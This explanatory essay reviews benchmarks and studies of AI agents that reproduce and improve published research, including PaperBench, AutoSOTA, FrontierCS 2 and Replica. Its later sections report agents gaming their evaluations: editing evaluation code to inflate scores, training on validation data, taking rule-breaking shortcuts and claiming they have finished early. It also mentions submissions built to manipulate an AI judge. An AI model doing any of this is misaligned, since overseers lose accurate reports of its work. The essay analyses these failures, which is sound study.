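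The assumption that errors are independent is also wrong. If it were right, an agent with a 59% chance of passing each criterion would pass fewer than one task in 100,000, but GPT-6 Astra passed 13 of 93. It must therefore get nearly everything right on some tasks and a great deal wrong on others. A plausible reason is that one mistake in the setup can spoil every result that depends on it.

Which score matters depends on how the reproduction will be used. An attempt that is 60% right may save a lot of time for a researcher who plans to check and finish the work. But a system like AutoSOTA needs a correct baseline to measure whether a change is an improvement, so a mostly correct reproduction may be of little use to it.

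### What happens as the work gets longer

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how errors add up. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses the code of four machine-learning papers. The researchers removed one or more important functions, averaging about 26 lines each, and had agents rewrite them from the paper's description. An agent passed if every result was within 5% of what the original code produced.

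With one function missing, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the time. Its rate fell to 9.6% with two missing, and most models almost never passed with five missing. If success on each function were independent, the expected rate with two missing would be 13.3% (36.5% squared), so the actual drop was a little steeper. Attempts with more missing functions also had to pass more tests, which may explain some of the drop. Newer models would surely score higher, but any success rate below 100% would still multiply across functions, lowering the pass rate as more are removed.

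Debugging rescued only some of the failed runs. The first version of the code crashed in 69.4% of runs. Agents fixed the crash in 29.1% of runs, but ended up with a correct program in only 18.6%. More than a third of the fixed programs therefore ran but gave the wrong answer.

In biology, by contrast, a test can specify the method and compare the results automatically. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies and instructions on which tools and settings to use. The agents had to produce 138 data files, such as tables of how gene activity differs between groups. A program compared each file with the published one, using a threshold that experts helped set. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the files well enough to preserve their main biological meaning.

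Averaged over 13 models, the success rate was 30% for files made directly from the raw data, 44% for files one step later, and 24% for anything after that. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors build up over a long analysis. The lower rate at the last stage fits this, but the rise at the second stage means that the kind of analysis also matters. The amount of data made a bigger difference, with models averaging 10% on studies with more than 100 GB of raw data and 36% on the rest. A weakness of automatic comparison is that it also penalizes formatting mistakes, which lost Claude Opus 5 points on three studies.

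### How far can an AI judge be trusted?

Grading a single PaperBench attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, for most of the grading. To check the model's grades, they graded attempts at five papers by hand. The model had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines how often the model's verdicts are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The model disagreed with the human grade on about one requirement in six.

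Some of these errors cancel out in an average over hundreds of requirements, but they make it hard to confirm that a reproduction is perfect. If the errors were spread evenly, a flawless attempt would score about 83%. Opus 4.6 gave the 93.0% score, so it is probably either more accurate or more lenient than o3-mini, but Qwen reports no test that would show which.

PaperBenchX grades submissions with an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and automatic checks of details such as units and numerical tolerances. Wu, Tu and colleagues tested the grading with deliberately damaged submissions, including some with instructions meant to manipulate the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded its own attempts. It came fourth, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but a second judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

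The judge matters even more when its scores also train the agent. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers. Each task hides one figure of results, and the agent has to run an experiment to reproduce it. It has 60 minutes and a seventh of one GPU, so it often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the same claim. An AI judge scores the figure, the support for the claim, the method, the use of computing time and the agent's honesty.

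The researchers then used 242 of these tasks to train Faraday, an agent based on a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on these tasks. It also outscored both on 60% of the 68 other tasks, which came from papers applying AI to science. Its average score on those 68 tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

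Faraday is a small model that beat larger ones, but it had help, because it can call on GPT-5.5 to write its code. It learned to direct the larger model. In one task, the experiment was meant to show that a network could learn precise timing. When training failed at first, the coding tool tried to build the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. Before Faraday's own training, the same 27-billion-parameter model with the same tool scored lowest of all the agents, so the improvement did not come just from adding a second model.

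It is less clear how much better human experts would judge Faraday's work to be. Falck and colleagues measured agreement between rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The judge's agreement with human experts was 0.19, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.30. Agreement was low partly because the study used tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed. In a second study, they selected cases where the judge put Faraday well ahead, and experts ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41. They note that cases selected this way cannot show whether experts would prefer Faraday on average.

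### When the agent sets its own targets

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) introduces a workflow called Paper-replication and tests it in 12 runs on four papers. It reports that the agents listed 158 results to reproduce across these runs and matched all of them without using the original authors' code.

Agents tend to say they have finished before they have, a common problem that the workflow is designed to address. For each target, the agent has to record the code and settings it used, the run that produced the result, a comparison with the paper and where the result appears in the final report. A separate program checks these records, and the job isn't complete until every target passes. The program also looks for files copied from the paper, so an agent can't submit the original figure.

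However, the agent chooses the targets and decides how close a result has to be. Hans and Bilionis found that repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets and used different kinds of rules for accepting a match. The runs also varied in how close their numbers came to the paper's, how long they took and how many earlier attempts they replaced. Two runs can therefore both match every target but reproduce the paper to different standards. The papers may also have been favourable cases, since they include well-known methods with many public implementations, and Bilionis co-wrote one of them. The records make an agent's work much easier to check, but 158 out of 158 is not comparable with a score on a test that someone else set.

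### Time and cost

Most attempts take hours, and where researchers report the cost, it ranges from under a dollar to several hundred dollars.

| Test | Time per attempt | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (2025) | Up to 12 hours | About $400 with o1, plus $66 for grading |
| PaperBenchX | 5.6 hours on average; limits of 4 to 72 hours | Not reported |
| Replica | Up to 1 hour | Not reported |
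| AutoExperiment | About 11 minutes with GPT-4o; limit of 30 minutes | Limit of $1 for the model |
| BixBench3 | 6.8 hours on average; longest 24 hours | $43 on average; highest $525 |

Working longer does not reliably lead to a better reproduction. In PaperBenchX, Fable 5.1 averaged 113 turns per task and scored 58.2%, almost the same score as GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 349 turns. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 373 turns and scored 45.5%. On the phone antenna task, it took 1,024 turns and scored 15.3%. In BixBench3, the models with the best scores had moderate running times and turn counts.

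Starting again from scratch can help more. On AutoExperiment tasks with one missing function, GPT-4o passed 35.3% on a single try and 48.2% when any of five tries could count. This gain is useful in practice only if someone can tell which of the five tries is right. When Kim and colleagues had the models choose among their own attempts, the models recovered only part of the gain.

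## How often do agents beat the published result, and with what kind of change?

Li and colleagues report that AutoSOTA beat the original method on 105 papers, which is 84% of the papers they kept and 14% of the papers they tried. The lower rate includes papers where the system never got the original code running, which it must do before it can improve a method.

### From 2,347 papers to 105

Screening for new methods and usable code left 2,347 papers from eight AI conferences. Running all of them would have taken too much computing power, so Li and colleagues chose 745 to try. They then dropped papers whose software would not install or whose experiment took more than four GPU-hours, which left 125. AutoSOTA improved the results of 105 of these, and Li and colleagues class the other 20 as invalid.

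The 84% measures how often the system improves a method once the code runs at an affordable cost. The 14% measures how often it gets all the way from a published paper with code to an improvement. Someone with a list of papers to improve should expect a result closer to the lower figure, unless they already know that the code works and the experiments are small. (Dividing by 2,347 gives 4.5%, but this isn't a success rate, because the system never tried 1,602 of those papers.)

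However, the 14% probably understates AutoSOTA's skill. A paper that needs 50 GPU-hours was dropped because it exceeded the compute budget, and AutoSOTA might have improved it with more time. Li and colleagues do not say how many of the 620 dropped papers exceeded the budget and how many failed to install. The success rate on papers within that budget could therefore be anywhere from about 14%, if nearly all the dropped papers failed to install, to about 84%, if nearly all of them exceeded the budget.

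Both figures count any valid gain as a success, however small. Requiring a gain of at least 2%, the target for several of the papers, would reduce the number of successes from 105 to 65, which is 52% of the papers kept and 9% of those tried.

None of the 105 papers comes from CVPR or ICCV, although both computer vision conferences were among the eight. Vision models often take a long time to train, so the limit of four GPU-hours may have excluded their papers, or the 745 may have included few of them.

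### What the five hours cover

Li and colleagues put the average running time at about five hours per paper, which implies that most of the experiments were small. Each of the 10 to 16 iterations in a typical run repeats the paper's evaluation. An experiment at the limit of four GPU-hours would occupy the system's two GPUs for two hours, so measuring the baseline and trying ten changes would take 22 hours. To fit in five hours, each evaluation could take only about half an hour.

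The average appears to cover only the papers that AutoSOTA improved. If so, it leaves out the time the system spent on the 620 papers that dropped out. Almost six papers dropped out for every one improved, so if the system spent an average of one hour on each dropped paper, the total time per improvement would rise by nearly six hours. The average also leaves out the work of the people who built the system and audited its results, and Li and colleagues do not report what the language models cost to run.

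AutoSOTA starts with a method that already works, a metric that someone else chose, and code that runs the whole evaluation, so comparing these five hours with the months that researchers may spend on a paper would be misleading.

### How large are the gains?

The 105 gains in Li and colleagues' table of results range from 0.02% to 63.64%, with a mean of 7.5% and a median of 2.7%. The paper's averages for two kinds of change, 8.82% for 64 papers and 5.67% for 41, combine to about 7.6%. Both means are lower than the average of "nearly 10%" given in the introduction.

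| Gain | Papers | Share of the 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 23 | 22% |
| 1% to 3% | 31 | 30% |
| 3% to 10% | 25 | 24% |
| 10% to 20% | 15 | 14% |
| Above 20% | 11 | 10% |

The mean is far above the median because agents improved the results of a few papers by a large amount. The 26 papers with gains above 10% account for three quarters of the total gain. For a typical paper in the set, an improvement of 2% or 3% is therefore a better guess than 7.5% or 10%.

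A gain of that size may still matter, because many published methods beat their predecessors by only a few per cent. Li and colleagues find that AutoSOTA's average gain in computer vision was close to the gains in the original papers. The smallest gains are harder to interpret, since a change of 0.1% can easily come from chance differences between runs.

### Why the percentages are hard to combine

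The 7.5% average combines gains that are not on the same scale, because each is a percentage of a different measure. The size of a percentage often depends on how researchers choose to express the result. If a classifier improves from 90% to 92% accuracy, the same two extra correct answers in every hundred can be reported as a 2.2% rise in accuracy or as a 20% reduction in the error rate, from 10% to 8%.

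One of AutoSOTA's largest gains shows how much this can matter. On a vehicle-routing paper, it reduced the optimality gap, which is how much longer the program's routes are than the best ones, from 0.914% to 0.444%. Relative to the original gap, that is an improvement of 51.4%. But if the best routes have a length of 1, the program's routes went from 1.00914 to 1.00444:

(1.00914 − 1.00444) / 1.00914 ≈ 0.0047

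The routes became about 0.47% shorter, which is the number a delivery company would care about. Researchers who compare routing programs have good reason to use the gap to the optimum instead, because every decent program is already close to it. Replacing 51.4% with 0.47% in the table would lower the mean for all 105 papers from 7.5% to 7.0%.

Some measures also leave more room for improvement than others. An error can fall by at most 100%, while a program's speed can double or triple. The table does not list the measure for each paper, so readers cannot convert the gains to a common scale. They also cannot tell from the table what improved by 63.64% in the largest gain, which is for a method that makes a neural network provably forget part of its training data.

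The median gain is 5.3% for the 26 papers from ACL, a conference on language processing, and 1.3% for the 26 from ICML, a machine-learning conference. Part of this difference between fields may arise because the language papers had weaker code or used measures that produce larger percentages.

The same caution applies to comparisons between systems. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent from Google that also writes papers about its results. The agent beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems from recent publications (80%), with an average relative gain of 25.2%. Its success rate is close to AutoSOTA's 84%, but its average gain is more than three times as large. Without knowing the measures and the spread of the gains, we can't tell whether ScientistTwo made better discoveries or was tested on problems where percentage gains tend to be larger.

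### Algorithms and settings

Li and colleagues classed 64 of the 105 improvements as algorithmic innovation, which includes new loss functions, replaced operations and restructured networks. They classed the other 41 as parameter optimisation, such as a better learning rate or a different number of samples. The algorithmic changes produced an average gain of 8.82%, compared with 5.67% for the parameter changes.

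This fits the reasoning behind AutoSOTA's forced leaps, but the evidence is fairly weak. If the two largest gains in the table were both algorithmic, leaving them out would lower the average gain from algorithmic changes from 8.8% to 7.2%. Some papers also had more room for improvement than others, so the comparison does not show that a structural change would have beaten tuning on the same paper.

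A more basic problem is deciding what counts as innovation. Li and colleagues describe six cases in detail, including the study of moral values and word associations, and the other five vary widely.

| Case | Measure | Baseline | Final result | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR-Spec | Words or word parts generated per second | 674.58 | 765.27 | 13.44% |
| Protein binding | Correlation with the true effect of mutations | 0.4897 | 0.5655 | 15.48% |
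| Neural MJD | Average error of stock forecasts (lower is better) | 17.127 | 14.096 | 19.0% |
| Image quality | Correlation between predicted and reference scores | 0.7803 | 0.8012 | 2.68% |
| Vehicle routing | Gap to the best routes (lower is better) | 0.914% | 0.444% | 51.4% |

### A bug in FR-Spec

FR-Spec speeds up language models through speculative decoding. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens (words or parts of words), and the large model checks all the guesses at once. The more guesses the large model accepts, the faster the text appears.

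AutoSOTA found that the large model was accepting guesses at an abnormal rate. It traced the problem to a line of code that reused the wrong list of tokens after each check, so the next round started from corrupted input. Deleting the line produced the largest part of the gain. The agent then moved the end-of-text check from the CPU to the GPU and removed unnecessary waiting between the two. A small change to the settings added a little more.

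The repair makes FR-Spec work as intended and adds no new method. If the paper's own experiments had the same bug, its results understate how good the idea was. The repair is still valuable, perhaps more so than a clever modification would be, because anyone who uses the code benefits from it. It also took real diagnosis, since the bug didn't crash the program.

### Adding an older model to a newer one

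The protein paper's neural network learns from data to predict how a mutation changes the strength with which two proteins bind. The repository also contained predictions from FoldX, an older program that calculates binding energy from physical principles. AutoSOTA averaged the two sets of predictions, weighting the network 60% and FoldX 40%.

The agent first had to fix a mismatch in the data, because mutation names were spaced differently in the two files. Only 63% of the rows matched before the fix, and all of them matched afterward. The combined prediction also had an 11.0% higher overall correlation and a 7.7% lower typical error on each structure.

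Averaging models is one of the most dependable ways to raise a score, because when two models make different mistakes, their errors partly cancel. It works especially well here, since one model relies on data and the other on physics. But averaging doesn't improve the neural network itself. The result shows only that a mixture beats the network alone, not which approach to protein binding is better. The system chose the mixture's weights by trying many of them.

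### Better sampling in Neural MJD

Neural MJD forecasts stock prices by simulating many possible futures, in which prices drift randomly and sometimes jump. Its forecast depends on an average over these simulations, so it contains some random noise. AutoSOTA reduced this noise by increasing the number of simulations to 300 and introducing antithetic variates. This standard technique pairs each random draw with its mirror image, so a draw that pushes prices up is matched by one that pushes them down.

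The benefit comes from how the errors of the two simulations relate to each other. If each has a variance of σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

For two independent simulations, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/2. Mirror-image simulations usually have a negative ρ, which lowers the variance further without more simulations. AutoSOTA also doubled the weight that training gives to the accuracy of the average forecast. Training got worse when it tried more than 300 simulations. It rejected two other changes that slightly improved the predicted probabilities but not the average error.

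The agent identified where the noise came from and made good use of a textbook method to reduce it. The gain is slightly smaller than the 19.0% in the table, which compares the final error with the 17.411 in the original paper. Compared with the baseline that AutoSOTA measured on its own machines, the error fell by 17.7%.

### Pooling features for image quality

In the image-quality paper, a vision model divides a picture into patches and computes features for each one, plus a summary of the whole picture. The original program compressed these into a single description before predicting the quality score. AutoSOTA instead used the whole-picture summary, the average over all patches, and the maximum over all patches as three separate descriptions, on the hypothesis that compressing everything into one discarded local defects such as a blurred corner. The maximum keeps a strong signal from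 a single patch that the average would dilute.

This change alters the model's design, unlike the FR-Spec repair, and there is a plausible reason for it to help. Combining average and maximum pooling is a familiar technique in computer vision, and Li and colleagues call it a classic approach. The 2.68% gain is almost exactly the median for all 105 papers, so this may be the most representative of the six cases.

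### Buying accuracy with computing time

The vehicle-routing program uses a neural network to plan routes for vehicles with limited capacity. AutoSOTA changed the function that decides how much each specialised part of the network contributes. It also had the program solve 128 transformed versions of each problem instead of 8, and added two classical repair procedures. One reverses part of a route when that shortens the route, and the other moves individual customers between vehicles.

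As a result, the running time rose almost 28-fold, from about 3.7 to 103 seconds. Li and colleagues describe this as a deliberate trade of speed for better routes, and it may be a very good one for a company that plans its routes overnight. The result is weaker evidence of research ability, because the original program would probably also have found better routes in 103 seconds. Running both versions for the same length of time would show how much of the improvement came from the extra time. Li and colleagues also do not report how much each change contributed, so the network itself may account for only a small part of the improvement.

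These cases resemble the work of a well-read and persistent engineer. All of them apply existing techniques, including the two that come closest to new methods, the pooling design and the multi-step graph filter from the moral-values paper. Much published research also applies a known technique to a new problem. Li and colleagues chose these cases to show what the system can do, so the remaining 99 are unlikely to contain many more original ideas.

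### Deleting the contribution and asking for a better one

AutoSOTA's agents can see the published solution and add to it. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) remove that advantage in *FrontierCS 2*, a test led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They take the code behind a paper, delete the part that implements its contribution, and ask an agent to write a replacement that beats the original.

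The benchmark has 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, from databases and cryptography to robotics. One task is an original code-breaking challenge, and the other 47 come from 44 papers, some of which supply more than one task. Nine tasks are in machine learning and six are in the software systems that support it, so a little under a third of the benchmark is directly about AI.

Each agent has five hours and may edit only the files that held the deleted code. It has no internet access, so it cannot download the original. At any point it can submit a version of its code to a separate program, the judge, which returns a score on a set of development tests. The agent cannot access the judge's code, the original solution or a further set of tests. At the end, it must choose one version to run on the hidden tests.

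To pass, the agent's code must meet the threshold for every measure on every hidden test. It usually has to run faster than the original, while quality may only need to stay close to the original's. In a task based on SVG-EAR, a method for generating video faster, the new code may take at most 96% of the original time, and three measures of image quality have to stay within narrow limits. The speed requirement also reduces the advantage of a model that memorized the deleted code during training, since an exact copy would be too slow.

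### Who passes, and how often

Mang and colleagues tested 12 agents, with one attempt per task. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. No other agent passed half. Between them, the 12 agents passed 32 tasks, four more than Opus 5.5 alone.

By early December 2026, the public leaderboard covered 20 models. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon passed 26 tasks each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 24 and GPT-6 Astra passed 22. No other model passed more than 11. Gemini 4 Argon's count is higher than in the original paper, probably because the leaderboard includes newer attempts. The leading models cost about $17 to $40 per task.

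Small differences between the leading models are weak evidence that one is better than another. With 48 tasks and one attempt at each, a pass rate near 58% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points from chance alone, which is more than three tasks. Faisal also reports continuous scores of 51.3 for Opus 5.5, 51.0 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50.7 for Sonnet 5.5. The benchmark's developers consider these differences noise.

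To compare agents and tasks on one scale, Mang and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the kind that examiners use for school tests. It gives each agent a strength θ and each group of related measures a difficulty β. The chance that an agent beats the original on a group of measures is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + u − β))

where u describes how much better or worse one attempt went than the agent's strength would predict. Passing a task requires success on every group in the same attempt. By this model, the median task is about as hard as the strongest agent can handle, meaning that this agent would pass it about half the time.

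In the model, u has a large estimated standard deviation of 2.04. If an agent has an even chance of beating the original on some measure in an ordinary attempt, its chance is 89% in an attempt that goes one standard deviation better and 11% in one that goes one standard deviation worse. This spread may come partly from luck and partly from some agents suiting particular tasks. One attempt per task is not enough to separate these explanations, but repeated attempts might solve several of the 16 tasks that no agent passed.

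FrontierCS 2's 58% is not directly comparable with AutoSOTA's 84%. AutoSOTA starts with the complete method, needs to improve only one main measure, and sees its score on that measure throughout its search. On FrontierCS 2, the agent has to replace the missing part and meet every threshold on tests it has never seen. The 58% is therefore stronger evidence of ability, although many of the FrontierCS 2 tasks reward fast code more than new scientific ideas.

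### Why good attempts still fail

Most attempts that scored higher overall than the original still failed, because they missed at least one threshold. In one task Faisal describes, Opus 5.5 had the best overall score of any agent but fell short on two of the 24 test articles.

SVG-EAR, whose result no agent beat, shows the same problem. Video models spend most of their time on attention, the step that compares each part of a video with the others. SVG-EAR calculates the most important comparisons exactly and estimates the rest. It predicts where the estimates will be worst and spends its limited time there. GPT-6 Astra kept this design but replaced the prediction with a measurement. Every few steps, its version calculates a small sample of the comparisons exactly, checks how large the error would be with different amounts of computation, and uses the smallest amount that is accurate enough.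 The agent also corrected a bias in SVG-EAR's estimate.

The agent's program ran faster than the original on every clip, and its output was on average closer to the exact calculation. It failed because image quality dropped too far on two clips. Most of the other agents also beat the original's speed on every clip, but none kept image quality within the limits on all of them.

How much such a failure matters depends on the purpose. A researcher might well publish Astra's version with a note about the two clips, but a company that wanted to replace the original without checking every video would need the stricter standard. The pass rate therefore probably understates how often an agent produces something a researcher could use.

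A pass can also overstate an agent's success, because it does not reflect drawbacks that nobody measured. One task involves a circuit that decides which data packet a network device should send next. Only Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol passed. In the original circuit, each operation begins by reading a counter from memory and checking whether the previous operation has just changed it. Argon kept the memory but did the check while the read was still under way. Opus 5.5 moved all the counters into registers, which are faster but take up more of the chip. Its circuit was the fastest, but also the largest of those that passed, and it cannot handle queues as large as the original was designed for. It still ranked first overall, because the score did not include size. Similarly, in the vehicle-routing case, the gap fell but the running time grew.

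The limit on tries may be another obstacle for agents doing machine-learning research. On most tasks that run on ordinary processors, an agent can submit up to 100 versions for a development score. On eight of the nine machine-learning tasks, the limit is between three and eight, and on seven of those eight, each score requires GPU time. Agents can also run their own experiments on those seven, but often with less than two GPU-hours for the whole task. Mang and colleagues do not break down the passes by field, so it is unclear whether these limits made the machine-learning tasks harder in practice.

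### An idea from disk storage

The most original change that Mang and colleagues describe came from Muse Wonder 1.0, which was not among the top models. The task was based on QuarterPIR, a method for looking up a database entry without revealing to the server which one. In the original method, the server sends a correction value for every group of entries with each answer. The client needs only one of these values, but requesting it would reveal where its previous lookup went.

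Muse Wonder replaced all these values with two checksums. The client already knows the only two groups, i and j, in which its own values can differ from the server's. It has to find two unknown differences, dᵢ and dⱼ. A plain sum and a weighted sum over all groups give it two equations:

dᵢ + dⱼ = A

wᵢdᵢ + wⱼdⱼ = B

As long as the weights wᵢ and wⱼ differ, the client can solve these for both unknowns. The server sends the same kind of sums every time, so it learns nothing new. RAID-6 disk arrays use this construction to recover the contents of two failed disks. According to Faisal, the construction made each lookup 27% smaller.

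The mathematics is old, but recognising that it solved this problem took some insight, and no other agent that passed reduced the lookups by nearly as much. The solution contains an idea that the original paper had not used, although Faisal is right that the benchmark's tasks measure code and not ideas, because agents rebuild contributions that already exist. The idea had almost no visible effect on the scores. Most agents passed the task, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a much smaller reduction in lookups. Mang and colleagues discovered the checksums only by reading the code, so a count of passes cannot show how often agents have ideas like this.

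### Is it better to try many ideas or refine one?

If good ideas are rare, how an agent searches for them should matter. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compared three search strategies on eight basic problems in machine learning, such as learning from few examples, retaining old knowledge while learning new tasks, and protecting private training data. Each problem came with a working repository, an established method as the baseline, and sections of code that the agent could not change.

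The AI Scientist tested a wide range of ideas in parallel. AIDE used a tree search, returning to promising versions to branch out from them. The researchers asked Claude Code to improve a single line of work step by step. The broad search did best, and agents whose ideas differed more from each other tended to achieve larger gains. Zou and colleagues add that agents also need some depth, because an idea dropped after one failed attempt hasn't been tested fairly.

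This offers some support for AutoSOTA's varied idea library and forced leaps. The need for depth is also a reason to keep the honeymoon period.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strategy. The three agents also differ in their tools and instructions, and Claude Code often stopped before finishing the task, which would have hurt its results under any strategy. The models date from 2025, when stopping early was a common weakness. Model capability could also explain part of the link between variety and success, if more capable models both have more varied ideas and carry them out better. A cleaner experiment would give one current agent a fixed number of trials on the same problems, and have it test many ideas in some runs and a few in others.

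## Are the reported gains real?

An agent that tests many ideas has more chances to find a good one, but also more chances to get a high score by luck. It can also raise its score by learning from the test data, by breaking the rules of the evaluation, or by using more computing time than the original method had.

### Keeping the luckiest version

Suppose an agent makes 20 versions of a method, all exactly as good as the original, and their measured scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The agent keeps the version with the best score. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is

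1.87 × 0.5% ≈ 0.93%

even though nothing has improved. The agent will also report a success almost every time. If the original's score is one more draw from the same distribution, each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so a new version wins with a probability of 20/21, or 95%. With 12 versions, which is closer to a typical AutoSOTA run, the probability is still 92%. AutoSOTA's success rate of 84% therefore can't show on its own that the methods got better. The evidence has to come from the size of the gains.

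All 23 of AutoSOTA's gains below 1% are smaller than the 0.93% gain expected from luck if the random variation is 0.5%. If the variation is 1%, the expected gain from luck is 1.87%, which is more than AutoSOTA achieved on 40 of the 105 papers. Li and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary, so it is hard to know which figure is closer. They mention neither repeated runs with different seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices) nor a held-out set for the final score.

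AutoSOTA evaluates its best version once more at the end. On the stock-forecasting paper, the final error was only 0.012 higher than the lowest error during the search, so luck in a single run probably explains very little of the large gain. A final run can remove this kind of luck if it uses a new seed and the reported gain comes from that run. Luck in the choice of test examples remains, because the final run uses the same ones.

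The calculation above may exaggerate the problem, since it treats the 20 scores as independent. Versions tested on the same examples share much of their luck. An easy test set raises all their scores, so picking the best gains nothing from it. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect in their own AutoML program, which automatically chooses and tunes standard machine-learning models. They compared the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate they would have chosen on separate validation data. After 80 candidates, choosing by test score added an average of 0.27 percentage points of accuracy. A simple formula that assumes independent errors had predicted up to 1.30 points, although it estimates a slightly different quantity. The difference was zero on two thirds of the datasets, but 3.25 points on one.

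The typical test set in that study had about 6,000 rows. Luck matters far more with small test sets. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 fresh items, compared with 1 to 5 points higher with 256 test items. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would replace, so the loop had many chances to accept a harmful change by mistake.

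Some published comparisons between agent systems are vulnerable to the same problem. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods that improve an agent's prompts, stored skills or scaffold without changing the underlying model. They ran each method at least eight times per model and benchmark, and single-run scores typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 points. In the nine papers they surveyed that introduced such methods, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and only 6 of the 171 results averaged more than one run.

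Noise can also hide real gains. When Zeng and colleagues compared pairs of candidate skills using one trial each, the higher-scoring skill was the better one 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. Yet some candidates really were better, since the best of 100 for each task scored about 3 points higher than luck alone would produce. AutoSOTA may therefore have discarded some good ideas as well as kept some useless ones.

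More consistent evaluation can make a large difference. In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta tested a research agent on 30 past Kaggle competitions, in which people try to build the best model for a dataset. Earlier agents of this kind scored their own work, often splitting the data differently each time, and their results got worse in long runs. Many researchers blamed overfitting, meaning that the agents had fitted their models to quirks of the data they used for scoring.

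Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead divided the data once, kept that division fixed, hid the answers and scored every version in a separate container. By their estimate, this raised the agent's average position on the leaderboards by 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. Choosing the final version using data that had guided the search worked almost as well as using untouched data. They conclude that noisy scores had misled the agents and that the agents had not memorised the data.

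### Going back to the same test data

Repeated use of the same test set can also lead to overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) looked for this in 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Contestants see their scores on a public part of the test set, but the winner depends on a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores would be clearly lower than their public ones.

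Each competition had at least 1,000 submissions, but the public and private scores mostly stayed close together, and any overfitting among the best submissions typically made a difference of less than 1% in accuracy. The clearest exceptions had unusual data. One competition had only 90 public test examples, another had recordings from only seven people, and in a third the test data was not split randomly into public and private parts.

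This is reassuring about AutoSOTA's gains, since it makes about a dozen attempts per paper instead of thousands. But an effect of just under 1% would still be enough to account for many of the 23 smallest gains. An agent with access to a whole repository can also often see the test answers, which Kaggle contestants never see.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested how much this access matters. They had Claude agents improve models on eight datasets, from census records to language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds. When the agents saw only their scores, performance on fresh data improved along with those scores, with no sign of overfitting. The agents did just as well when they were told only whether a new version had beaten the previous best.

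Bertran and colleagues propose an explanation: good strategies are short. They had another agent summarise a strategy in 32 tokens, then gave the summary to a fresh agent that had never seen the validation data and asked it to rebuild the model. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the new model came within 5% of the original's performance or beat it. A 32-token summary can't contain much information about the peculiarities of a dataset.

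The researchers then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". For several tasks they also made the dataset smaller or added wrong labels, so that agents would gain by memorising. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. The researchers also checked whether a fresh agent, given a short summary, could reproduce the gains. This check caught all 38 cases and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

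AutoSOTA falls between these two experiments. Its agents work in repositories that may contain the test data, but their instructions forbid them to train on it. The Kaggle evidence suggests that scoring against a large test set a dozen times does little harm, but it can't rule out that an agent with access to the answers used them.

### Breaking the rules

AutoSOTA has a supervisor because its agents took invalid shortcuts more often than the developers had expected. In an audit of the 125 papers that reached the search, Li and colleagues classified 20 (16%) as "Optimization Failure". They first define this category as papers where the system found no improvement, but a few paragraphs later they describe the same 20 as cases where the supervisor failed to detect or prevent possible violations.

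If the 20 papers simply showed no gain, the audit gives no estimate of how often agents broke the rules. If all 20 involved violations, the supervisor missed invalid results on about one paper in six, and only the later audit caught them. The second reading fits better with Li and colleagues' statement that the system found gains "in all tested cases". They don't explain how the audit worked, so it is unclear how many violations it might have missed among the other 105 papers.

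Other tests confirm that this problem is common. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) describes runs in which two models worked on three machine-learning tasks without being told to cheat. In half the runs, the agent tried to change the evaluation program or how it reported the score. The logs contained no attempts to open forbidden training or test files. Some edits may have been harmless, because the count includes any change to the main evaluation file. But when the agents could edit the evaluation, reported scores were often higher than the true ones, and locking the evaluation reduced this inflation to about zero. A locked file therefore protects more dependably than a written rule like AutoSOTA's, at least against this shortcut.

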